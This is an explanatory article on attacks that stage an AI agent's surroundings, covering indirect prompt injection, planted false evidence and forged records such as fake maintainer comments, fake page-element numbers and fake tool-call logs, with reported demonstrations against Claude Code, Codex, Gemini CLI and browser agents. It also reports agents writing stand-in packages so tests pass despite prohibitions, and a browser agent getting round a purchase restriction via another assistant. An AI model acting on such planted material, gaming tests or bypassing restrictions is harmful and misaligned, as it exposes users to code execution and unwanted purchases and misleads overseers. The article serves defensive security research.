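# Staged surroundings as an attack on AI agents that infer goals from context

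## How does an agent work out what is wanted from its surroundings?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a command line and reading the results until it has finished the task. People tend to give agents short requests, so the agent has to infer the rest from its surroundings, such as the files in a folder, a web page, an error message, a note stored last week or, for a robot, the state of a room. An attacker who can arrange these surroundings can mislead the agent about what its user wants, or about what has already happened, without ever giving it a command. Staged surroundings are content or objects that an attacker has arranged for this purpose. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, which reaches a model through material the agent fetches rather than through the user's message.

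### The loop and the context

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because one of its engineers, Bolin (2026), describes how it runs in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

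The harness appends text and does not overwrite it, so a sentence the agent read at the third step is still in the model's input at the fortieth. In very long jobs, though, when the text nears the model's limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost at that point.

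An agent's context is everything its model reads before its next step. Much of it is in place before the user's request arrives. In Codex, the prompt already contains general instructions, a list of tools, a description of what the agent may do, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the working folder. Claude Code's context also includes file contents, command outputs, a file of project notes, and a memory file that the agent writes as it works. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide such material into instructions, which come mainly from the developer and the user, and agent data, which the agent retrieves or generates. The data isn't meant to control the agent, but the model still bases its decisions on it, and no enforced boundary separates it from the instructions in the context.

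### What "get this project running" leaves open

Suppose a user opens a repository, a folder of code that somebody else wrote, and types "get this project running". The request does not name the version of the programming language, the packages the code depends on, or which of several programs in the folder the user means. "Running" might mean that a page opens in a browser, or that the tests pass. The program might need a real database or a dummy one. The user may well not notice that these details are missing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even where an assistant could reasonably take the request in several ways. Anthropic's product documentation also encourages this habit by telling users that they need not specify which files to read or what commands to run.

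An agent can usually work out what is wanted from the files in the project folder. Designers of setup agents specify where to look, and their lists differ. The prompt in *EnvPilot* (2026) directs the agent first to the scripts that build and test the project automatically, then to the lists of required packages, the README (the project's introductory file), and finally other configuration files. The setup agent in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) starts with the notes for contributors and checks its work by running the tests. Agents can also use smaller clues. A file name with "old" in it suggests which of two configurations is current, and an error message about a missing package suggests the next command. If a project maintainer has already explained to someone else in a ticket how to get past the same error, the agent may need no other clue.

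In practice, agents may consult fewer sources than their designers list. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested setup agents on four small repositories, each of which needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. A notes file in every repository explained where the package normally came from, but in the first runs most agents never opened it. They tried to install the package, met an error, wrote a stand-in and got the tests to pass. SetupX, an agent running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, did this in all 16 runs without a rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs after Matter added an explicit prohibition to the prompt. The agents took passing tests to be what their user wanted, although their designers had built them around testing, so the models did not arrive at that goal unaided. The samples are also small.

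An agent could ask what is wanted, but agents in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) usually did not. The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with versions in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions are vague or missing. In 20,160 runs of five models in four harnesses, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when the instructions were complete and 12.5% of the time when the goal was missing. Yet under three of the harnesses they asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks on average, and under the fourth in 26.6%. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished about as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke at least one unstated restriction every time they finished. This is partly an artefact of scoring agents against rules they had not been told, but they also rarely asked about unclear restrictions.

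Results are similar for operations work such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the environment fixed and varied only the wording of the request, sometimes using phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects. The study also switched off the step at which a human confirms each action. Across five pairings of agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than the task required. (The paper's abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs.) Neither study involved an attacker. The requests were harmless, the surroundings had not been staged, and the agents mostly acted on a guess.

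### Reasoning backwards from evidence

Working out what someone wants from incomplete words and from evidence in the surroundings is goal inference. An influential model of it comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing off to her next errand. An observer who wants to know can run planning in reverse: assume that people choose roughly efficient means to their ends, then look for the end that would make this behaviour sensible. Bayes' rule gives the idea a precise form:

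P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the observed actions. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way, and the second is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The observer calculates this product for every candidate goal and scales the results to add up to one. Prior plausibility is needed because any behaviour is compatible with countless goals, and a sufficiently elaborate goal will fit every turn in the path.

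Baker and colleagues tested the model on people who watched a dot move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated, at various pauses, which of three marked goals the dot was heading for. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, they rated the goal that the gap led to directly as less likely, as the model predicts. When participants judged a goal in retrospect, their answers had a correlation of 0.95 with a version of the model in which goals can change, and 0.92 with a crude rule that used only the dot's last move. In the third experiment, where participants had to predict a new path from old ones, the correlation was only 0.54 for the crude rule, compared with 0.96 for a version of the model with intermediate goals. People grew surer of an intermediate goal when the dot made the same detour from several starting points. Agreement among separate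 pieces of evidence strongly affects this kind of reasoning, which is a risk when one person can plant several of them.

An agent can infer what people want without seeing them act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room people have lived in is "already optimized for what humans want". In their example, Alice sends her household robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking about the room for some time, and most ways of doing that carelessly would have broken it. She therefore probably cares about the vase, so the robot should go round it.

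To turn this into a calculation, Shah and colleagues consider every history that could have ended in the room as the robot finds it. For each candidate set of preferences θ, they add up the probabilities of those histories, on the supposition that Alice held those preferences:

P(state | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in that state

The robot then adopts the preferences that make the observed state most probable and weighs them against its explicit instructions. In small grid worlds, a robot using this method avoided the vase. When a robot with no assigned task saw two apples in a basket near some trees, it harvested more. Shah and colleagues are not sure that this is desirable, since a robot might carry out the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

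If the robot knows where Alice started and the vase was nowhere near her route, the intact vase is no evidence that she cares about it, and the robot breaks it. The researchers also had to specify by hand the features of the world and the rules by which it changes, because without those rules it is hard to tell whether people produced some feature of a room or it came about by itself. Later work eased some of these limitations. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) recovered a particular skill from a single observed state in a physics simulator. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives another household example, in which a robot sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path and may infer that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

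Both founding models assume that nobody arranged the evidence to mislead. Under this assumption, the dot moves to get somewhere, and Alice walks round the vase because she likes it. Neither formula has a term for a person who acts to make an observer draw the wrong conclusion.

How much a piece of evidence should change an agent's mind depends on who might have put it there. In an invented example, an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want a trial copy of a program or the live one, and it finds a setup note that describes the trial copy. Honest colleagues leave such a note in 80% of the cases where people want a trial copy and in 20% of the cases where they want the live one. If a colleague wrote the note, the agent should now be 80% confident that the user wants the trial copy. But an attacker who wants that outcome would plant the note whatever the user had in mind, so a note from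 an attacker should leave the agent's confidence at 50%. If the agent thought, before reading the note, that there was an even chance an attacker controlled the file, it should be 60% confident, whereas an agent that never considers an attacker will be 80% confident every time.

The agent loop doesn't explicitly compute these probabilities. The model reads its context and produces the next step, and how closely its behaviour follows Bayes' rule has to be tested by experiment. The two papers are useful because they show what a sound inference from surroundings would need, including some estimate of who could have left the evidence.

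### Agents that act without a request

Some agents rely on context even more. Phone assistants already use the user's past activity to fill in details missing from a request. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for such assistants, divides these details into those that the history can show, such as a stable habit, and those that only the user can supply, such as what is special about today. A proactive agent also uses context to decide when and how to help, without a separate request each time. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such agents. Some spot chances to help in the user's ongoing activity, some combine that with long-term memory, and others support programmers or use a conversation to predict and prepare for what will come next.

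A proactive agent infers what the user needs from their history, stored preferences and current activity, and from any outside material it reads about the options. Outsiders can use that material to steer the agent, and there may be no request to check its work against. A user who asked an ordinary agent for a working project can at least see when it has produced something else.

### Who the attacker is

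Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this kind of attack, someone places text where a model is likely to retrieve it, and so affects another person's system from a distance. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once a model reads retrieved material. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on Bing's chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Web page text that was invisible to the human reader could steer the chatbot in the browser's sidebar. They also listed other routes, including social media posts, emails, code repositories, images, and snippets that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes in without realizing the danger. The systems they tested are out of date, but these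 routes are still open. An attacker who stages an agent's surroundings uses the same routes to plant evidence for the model to believe, rather than instructions for it to follow.

Choi and colleagues set out what has become a fairly standard model of the attacker in research on these attacks. The attacker is remote and can write to some source that the agent will later read, such as a review page, a shared document or an inbox. The attacker cannot tamper with the user's request, the developer's instructions or the agent itself. The tools and websites are not malicious and work as intended, but they carry text written by other people.

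When a user wants an agent to get a project running, quite a few people can write the clues it reads. Anyone with an account can usually comment on a public project's tickets. A contributor can change the setup notes if the maintainers accept the edit, and the author of a package controls its description. If the user copied the whole repository from a stranger, the stranger wrote every clue in it. Anyone who can leave an object or a sign where a robot's camera will pick it up has the equivalent of write access.

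Studies differ in what they assume about the attacker. Choi and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the format in which the agent receives its data. Wang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, a seller who can write only the material attached to its own product and knows nothing about the user.

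## How does a staged scene differ from a hidden command?

In the earlier example, a user asks an agent to get a stranger's project running. The installation fails with an error, and the agent finds a public ticket about it. An attacker who wants the agent to install a harmful package could post a command, a forged record or false evidence in that ticket.

A hidden command would be a comment telling any AI agent that reads it to install the package before doing anything else. The attack works if the agent obeys a stranger's comment as though its user had typed it.

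A forged record doesn't have to contain an order to the agent. For example, an attacker can format a comment so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate entry in which the project's maintainer recommends a package. If the user has told the agent to follow only the maintainer's advice, the agent installs the package in an attempt to follow that instruction.

With false evidence, the attacker openly posts a comment under an ordinary user name, saying that they had the same error and that the package fixed it. A second account, also the attacker's, agrees. The agent correctly reads both comments as the words of strangers, and installs the package because the comments resemble what people who had solved the problem would write.

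An agent that obeys the command has mistaken data for instructions, and one that trusts the forged entry is wrong about who wrote it. An agent that falls for the false evidence is wrong only about whether the comments are true, a mistake a careful programmer could also make.

Real attacks often combine staged scenes with hidden commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The email provides false evidence by mentioning documents that the recipient supposedly flagged at a meeting the previous Thursday. It also claims that the assistant has full authorization to look up employee profiles and gives it commands for handling them. In testing, the email worked half the time with one particular user request.

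### Two formulas, and the case they leave out

Choi and colleagues express planted commands and forged records as two formulas. They treat the model as a function, LLM(I, D), which takes instructions and data and returns tool calls and a final answer. The symbols are:

- I: the instructions.
- D_T: trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates by its own logic, such as the sender's address that a mail service attaches to a message.
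- D_U: untrusted data, which outsiders can control, such as the body of an email or a comment on a web page.
- D_A: the attacker's text.
- ‖: a sign for embedding, so that D_U ‖ D_A means untrusted data with the attacker's text inside it.
- ≈: almost the same output.

For a planted command, which they call instruction injection, the formula is:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

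The attacker's text arrives inside a comment or an email. If the attack succeeds, the agent produces almost the same output as it would if that text were part of its instructions.

For a forged record, or agent data injection, the formula is:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left side is unchanged because the attacker writes in the same place as before. On the right, the attacker's text is now part of the trusted data. The agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's version of a record, such as who wrote a comment or what an earlier tool call returned.

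False evidence fits neither formula, because the model doesn't miscategorize the text. It correctly treats the comments about the package as untrusted data. Choi and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their attack with fabricated experience in résumés, which a screening model processes "as untrusted data as is".

A third formula, with an honest comment of identical wording on the right-hand side, would hold for every model, safe or unsafe, because the model would receive the same input on both sides. Nothing in the context shows that the comment is false, so a model that perfectly separated instructions, trusted data and untrusted data could still be misled by it.

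Choi and colleagues cover this case with a rule that a model must not rely on untrusted data for sensitive decisions without proper validation. Applied strictly, the rule would stop a setup agent from using a stranger's README or tickets to decide what to install, even though its designers send it to those files for that purpose. In practice, an agent has to decide how much weight to give material that anyone could have written.

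### How far planted clues should raise belief

An invented example shows how this could work. An agent is considering whether its user wants the project's server to be open to the whole internet. Few users do, so the agent gives this goal a prior probability of 0.01. It then finds a configuration file with a public address, a note about outside visitors and a ticket that mentions a public demonstration. These clues appear together with probability 0.5 if the user has the goal and 0.0005 if not. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief should now be:

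(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0005) ≈ 0.91

The clues are 1,000 times as probable if the goal is true as if it is false (0.5 divided by 0.0005). This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the clues favour the goal.

Now suppose that attackers stage exactly these clues in 1% of the cases where the user does not have the goal. The clues then turn up in all of the staged cases and, by coincidence, in 0.05% of the rest, which makes a probability of about 0.0105. The agent's belief should be:

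(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0105) ≈ 0.32

The files are the same, but the likelihood ratio has fallen from 1,000 to about 48.

More clues of this kind cannot make up the loss. The probability of finding all of them is at most 1 if the goal is true. If the goal is false, it is still at least 0.01, because an attacker who stages the scene can plant the whole set. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.01 = 100. The agent began with odds of 1 to 99, so its odds can rise to at most 100 to 99, a belief of about 0.50.

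In general, if p is the prior probability of the goal and s is the staging rate, belief cannot rise above p / (p + s(1 − p)). The ceiling depends heavily on how plausible the goal was to begin with:

| Staging rate | Highest belief, prior 0.01 | Highest belief, prior 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.999 |

An agent that reasons this way is hard to convince that its user wants something strange. This reasoning protects it much less when the attacker only needs to sway its choice between two common readings of a request, for example about which of two plausible configurations to use.

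The same arithmetic applies outside computer security. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers in cryptography. It found that even a low rate of systemic failure, meaning a fault that affects all the evidence at once, makes high confidence very hard to reach. Past a certain point, more agreement can even reduce confidence. In the server example, suppose an honest project with this goal would contain each of ten clues half the time, independently of the others. All ten would appear in fewer than one honest project in 1,000, but in every staged one. A complete set should then lower belief that the user has the goal below the original 1%, provided that attackers do not stage clues for users who already have it.

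### Evidence outside the attacker's reach

The ceiling of 100 applies only to clues that the attacker can write. If the agent asks its user whether the server should be public, and attackers could fake the reply in only one case in 100,000, the likelihood ratio for that reply can reach 100,000. A message with a valid cryptographic signature and a setting that only the user can change have a similar advantage. Passing tests don't have this advantage, at least when the stranger who wrote the project also wrote the tests.

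Several sources can also justify more confidence than one, if no single attacker controls them all. Suppose attackers stage the project's notes in 1% of cases and, independently, a separate package index in 1%. They would stage both in only one case in 10,000, which raises the limit on the likelihood ratio to 10,000 and the limit on belief to 0.99. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, works through a similar case with witnesses who may each be lying. All three witnesses start with the same chance of lying, but when two agree and the third contradicts them, trust comes out at 83% for each of the two and 76% for the third. This reasoning requires independent witnesses, so two accounts in a ticket thread count as one if the same person could have opened both.

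This also explains why an attacker would forge a record. The forgery makes the attacker's text look like evidence from a source the attacker cannot write to, so even an agent that discounts strangers' comments may give it full weight.

The weak point of the calculation is the staging rate, which nobody knows for most places where agents read. The nearest measurement comes from hiring. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ for text that a computer can extract but a human reader cannot see. Its detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instruction to the model, only hidden material such as lists of skills or descriptions of experience.

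The calculation requires a share of résumés from applicants who lack the skills in question, but this figure is a share of all résumés. Some of the hidden skills may also be genuine, and the figure excludes lies in plain view. The rate has also varied over time. In the dataset with the longer history, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025.

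Attackers also respond to how much agents trust what they read. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which planted self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it, but stopped working when many did. Attackers also choose their targets, so an average over all repositories would probably understate the rate of attacks on one whose users have something worth stealing.

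Suspicion also causes failures. In the server example, 32% of the users whose projects contain the clues do want an open server, and an agent that always refused would fail all of them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) prove that there is such a trade-off in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. Suppose the approval is real in one case and made up by an attacker in another, and the agent can check nothing that would tell the two apart. The agent receives the same input in both cases, so any policy must give it the same probability of paying. Lowering that probability to stop more attacks also blocks more genuine refunds.

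Whether such pairs of states exist depends on what the agent can verify, and the proof does not show that they always do. The agent could tell these two apart by asking the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to grow as agents work with less supervision, because each method of checking covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent.

### Six classes of trap

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, in *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, offer a broader map of these attacks. By a trap they mean content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. They sort traps into six classes by the part of the system under attack:

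| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in a page's code that human visitors cannot see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording that tilts a summary |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Fabricated statements in a knowledge base the agent searches |
| Behavioural control | Action | Explicit commands to send private data to the attacker |
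| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal that sends many similar agents after one scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Use of the agent to exploit its overseer's cognitive biases |

Semantic manipulation comes closest to staged surroundings, since it aims to corrupt the agent's reasoning "without issuing overt commands". But it covers more than false evidence. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which shopping agents on a budget picked less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories, although nobody had told them anything false about food. The class also includes malicious instructions disguised as something innocent, such as a phishing attempt that claims to be a security exercise, and stories about a model's personality that the model later reads and acts out.

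Some false evidence belongs elsewhere in the table. Fabricated statements in a knowledge base, for example, count as a cognitive state trap. A misleading setup note might be semantic manipulation when the agent first reads it and a cognitive state trap once the agent has saved it to memory. Franklin and colleagues accept that their classes overlap. Their scheme helps identify which part of an agent needs protection, but it doesn't separate false evidence from hidden commands.

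The evidence for the classes is uneven. The paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the others. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* reports that Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both claims can be true if the demonstrations are small. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) has since turned four of the classes into benchmark tests, but its test for semantic manipulation covers only the stories about a model's personality.

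Authoritative wording may also not be the best way to mislead a model. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, had agents judge whether claims were true and planted false passages among the material they retrieved. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency produced wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for rumours. With one planted passage among ten, agents reached wrong verdicts in 40.2% of cases, compared with 7.9% with none. Going from three planted passages to five barely raised the rate. All five models date from 2024, so the rates themselves are out of date.

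### Deceptive paths and decoy machines

Researchers studied how to mislead an observer who infers goals before language-model agents existed. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) reverses the kind of inference that Baker and colleagues modelled with a moving dot. A traveller wants to reach a destination without an observer guessing which one it is. The naive observer judges the probability of each destination from the path so far and does not consider that the traveller might be trying to fool it.

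*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) summarizes the main definitions. A traveller's step is deceptive if it leaves the real goal looking no more probable than some other goal. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the real goal looks the most probable. Within a certain distance of the real goal, deception is no longer worth the effort, and the traveller should go straight there. One of Masters and Sardina's methods, as *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) describes it, is to walk first to the decoy nearest the real goal.

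*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) continues this research with a false goal that moves. The traveller can either stay midway between the real goal and the false one, so that its path favours neither, or head towards the false goal and turn away late.

An attacker who stages an agent's surroundings has an easier job than a traveller trying to deceive the same naive observer. The traveller must eventually arrive somewhere, so its movements give it away. The attacker can plant a setup note without going anywhere, and perhaps nothing will reveal the note's purpose until the agent has acted on it.

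Defenders of computer networks also stage scenes. A honeypot is a decoy machine, account or file that looks valuable but that honest users have no reason to touch. Anyone who does touch it is probably an intruder, and the time they spend there is wasted.

Similar traps can now be tried on AI intruders. *AgentLSD* (2026) places 14 kinds of trap in challenges for AI security agents. Each challenge can run with or without a trap and has the same intended solution either way, so any systematic difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the trap. This design would also suit other tests of staged surroundings, because it separates the effect of planted evidence from the mistakes an agent would make anyway.

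### Is it still prompt injection?

OpenAI does not consider this kind of manipulation a new class of problem. In its experience, the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people into giving away information or access. Spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, much as a company caps the refunds a customer service worker can give.

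Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also keep the term "prompt injection" but define it more broadly. To them, a prompt injection gives the agent a false picture of its context, such as who sent a request or what authority lies behind it. Planted text that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions is then a crude claim to authority, and an invented approval from the head of department is a more convincing one.

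There is a good case for treating staged scenes and hidden commands as one category. The same attackers use both, through the same routes, and readily combine them. The attack in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first supports misleading statements with made-up reasons, then instructs the model to use them in its answers. A defence against only the false evidence or only the instruction would address half of the attack.

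Many people still define prompt injection too narrowly, by the commands it contains. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines it as a class of attacks in which a model follows instructions embedded in outside content. Under that definition, two strangers who falsely recommend a package have not carried out a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also defines the attack as the injection of malicious instructions, although one example on the same page is an email containing misinformation.

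Detectors designed to find commands have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran existing tools on a sample that included 100 résumés with hidden text. One tool caught seven of the 100 and another caught five. A third tool caught 87, but fewer than one in 100 of the résumés it flagged had any hidden text. Zhang and colleagues' own tools did better by looking for text that human readers cannot see, but that method would not help against a false comment in plain view.

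Zhan and colleagues go further and argue that different attacks within a false environment need separate defences. Besides planting false passages, they built mazes of invented academic papers that cite one another in circles, so that an agent following the references wastes steps whether or not it believes the papers. They conclude that resistance to false passages is independent of resistance to mazes, but their main results are less clear-cut. Excluding one model that hardly followed references, the model that best resisted the false passages also entered the fewest mazes, and the same model did worst on both.

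OpenAI's approach is most convincing when the attacker needs the agent to do something recognizably dangerous, such as sending private data to a stranger. Limiting that action works whether the agent was obeying a command, trusting a forged record or drawing a reasonable conclusion from false evidence. But sometimes the harm is in the answer itself, as when a screening model ranks an applicant too highly or an assistant recommends the wrong apartment. A general limit on actions may also fail to stop the attack in the ticket, because installing a package is a routine step for a setup agent. In these cases the agent has to check who could have written the evidence and look for confirmation that the same person could not have supplied. Neither separating instructions from data nor authenticating records provides this check, so false evidence needs its own defences and tests, even if it is still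 called prompt injection.

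## Can an attacker forge the records an agent trusts?

Forged records like the maintainer's comment in the ticket example can fool real products. In July 2026, Choi and colleagues demonstrated agent data injection on well-known web and coding agents. The attacker only had to post ordinary content, such as a comment or a review, without breaking into an account or changing a website's database.

### Trusted data and strangers' words in one text

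Trusted data is data that an agent's tools or its own software generate, such as the sender's address on an email. It also includes the numbers that the agent's software assigns to buttons and links on a web page so that the model can refer to them, and the log of past tool calls, which lists the tools the agent has run and what they returned.

The model receives all of this in the same text as the emails, reviews and comments that outsiders wrote, with separators marking where each part begins and ends. In JSON, a common format for such records, quotation marks and colons separate a field's name from its contents, and curly brackets enclose each record. Other marks separate tool calls. If a model misplaces one of these boundaries, it may also misjudge who wrote the text on either side.

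Suppose an attacker sends an email whose body contains text laid out like a second email, with a colleague's address in the sender field. The mail tool correctly returns one message from the attacker, but the model may read it as two and attribute the second to the colleague. Choi and colleagues fooled both ChatGPT and Claude with this kind of forgery when the assistants had access to an inbox. When asked who had sent the message, the assistants named the person whose address the attacker had typed. On the workplace chat service Slack, an ordinary member's message led Claude Code to attribute sensitive content to the channel's administrator.

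An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), used the broader term "data injection" for any malicious data that doesn't explicitly instruct the agent to do something. This included text that an agent turns into instructions on its own initiative, as can happen when it looks up an installation guide while trying to help. The false comments about a package in the ticket example would count as data injection in this sense, but not as agent data injection.

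### Why imitation separators work

Older attacks on software also insert separators into text. In SQL injection, an attacker types a quotation mark into a web form, and the database treats what follows as part of a command. The parser, the program that reads the input, follows fixed rules, so the attacker has to supply exactly the right character. The usual remedy is to escape the character by putting a mark such as a backslash before it, so the parser treats it as ordinary text.

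Escaping doesn't reliably protect a language model, because the model has no fixed rule for where a record ends. It infers boundaries from context, so it may treat text that looks enough like a new record as a real one. Choi and colleagues found that models often read an escaped quotation mark as a real boundary. Attacks also worked with curly quotation marks, dollar signs and round brackets in places where JSON allows none of them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, five kinds of imitation succeeded in 35.8% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON records, so the choice of character made little difference.

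The paper documents this behaviour but does not trace its cause inside the models. One plausible explanation is that models learn from a lot of untidy text, where ignoring a wrong quotation mark usually gives the right meaning. Much of their usefulness comes from this tolerance for errors.

In the JSON attacks, the model misreads well-formed tool output that a strict parser would read correctly, so a tool that escapes everything properly can still pass on a successful forgery. *Agent Data Injection*, a summary of the research published by the Vietnamese IT company FPT IS, argues instead that the model misunderstands nothing, since the attacker forged the structure before it reached the model.

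### A product review that imitates a button

Web agents often give the model a simplified version of a page. A page-reading tool strips out the code and lists the buttons, links and pieces of text, each with a number. The agent keeps a separate map from these numbers to the real elements. When the model outputs a command to click number 7, the agent clicks whatever element the map lists under 7.

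In the first demonstration, the attacker posts a product review containing text that resembles an entry in this list. The fake entry describes a "Read More" button but uses the number of the shop's "Buy Now" button. When a user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of a review by clicking "Read More", and the agent's map sends the click to "Buy Now". The attacker has not changed the real buttons or the map, and the model is still working on the summary.

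In *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, Choi compares this to cross-site scripting, an old attack in which one user of a website posts code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Anyone with an ordinary account can launch the new attack on any site that shows its users' posts. The harm depends on what the chosen number controls. On a file-sharing service, for example, a forged file number could make an agent alter or share the wrong document.

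The attack worked on Anthropic's browser extension Claude in Chrome, Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse, and the open-source web agent Nanobrowser. All three numbered page elements in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number. Antigravity also gave the model each element's position on the screen, and forged coordinates made it click wherever the attacker chose.

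ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted because it labels elements with random strings that it generates while running. An attacker who writes a review beforehand cannot know which label the purchase button will have. Random labels do not protect Atlas from other manipulation, though. SecurityWeek describes an attack by the security firm Zenity that steered Atlas to Amazon, where Atlas put items in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Restrictions stopped Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so it had Amazon's AI assistant place the order.

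According to FPT IS, the click attack on Claude in Chrome still succeeded when the researchers repeated it in July 2026 with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 recognized the disguised button and the planted review only after it had placed the order. It then refused to click "OK" on the message that followed, although that click would only have closed the receipt.

### Forged authors and checks that never happened

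The researchers attacked coding agents by forging the name and role of a comment's author, much as in the ticket example. The tool that reads a ticket on the code-hosting site GitHub returns these details with each comment. When the user has asked for the maintainer's fix, the agents generally refuse to run a command that a stranger suggests under their own name. But if the command seems to come from a maintainer, the agents run it on the user's computer, which lets the attacker execute code there.

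Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI were all vulnerable. They read tickets through tools that GitHub publishes, and the forgery worked in both the JSON and the plain text that these tools return. The user in this scenario had taken a sensible precaution, and the agents would have respected it if they had read the author's name correctly.

In the third demonstration, the attacker forges the agent's own history. A user asks the agent to review an outsider's proposed change to a project and to merge it if it is good. Normally the agent reads the outsider's description of the change, then calls another tool to fetch the code. In the description, the attacker includes a fake copy of that tool call, with harmless code as its result. The agent mistakes this for a record of work it has already done. It reviews the harmless code, finds nothing wrong and issues the command to merge the real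 change, which it has never read.

In the test on Claude Code, the invented code fixed a password field on a login page, while the real change planted a malicious script on that page. Codex and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable. An imitation log gives an attacker more freedom than a forged name or button number, because it can contain any result from any tool. Choi and colleagues suggest that such a log could give a shopping agent price comparisons that the agent never made.

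The researchers reported all three attacks to the companies before publication, in January 2026 according to FPT IS. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied when the paper came out. According to FPT IS, Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the team had not heard of any released or planned fix. At that point nobody had reported an attack of this kind outside research.

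### Why approval prompts did not help

By default, the three coding agents ask for the user's permission before they run a command. In principle, this should let the user catch a forged comment by checking the ticket to see who wrote it. In the demonstration, however, Claude Code's permission request repeated the model's misreading and described the attacker's package as the one the maintainer had suggested, which made the forgery more convincing to the user.

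The prompt for the merge gave the command and the number of the proposed change, but not its contents. The agent's displayed reasoning referred to the harmless code. A developer who opened the real change would probably have noticed the script, but would then have been doing the review they had asked the agent to do.

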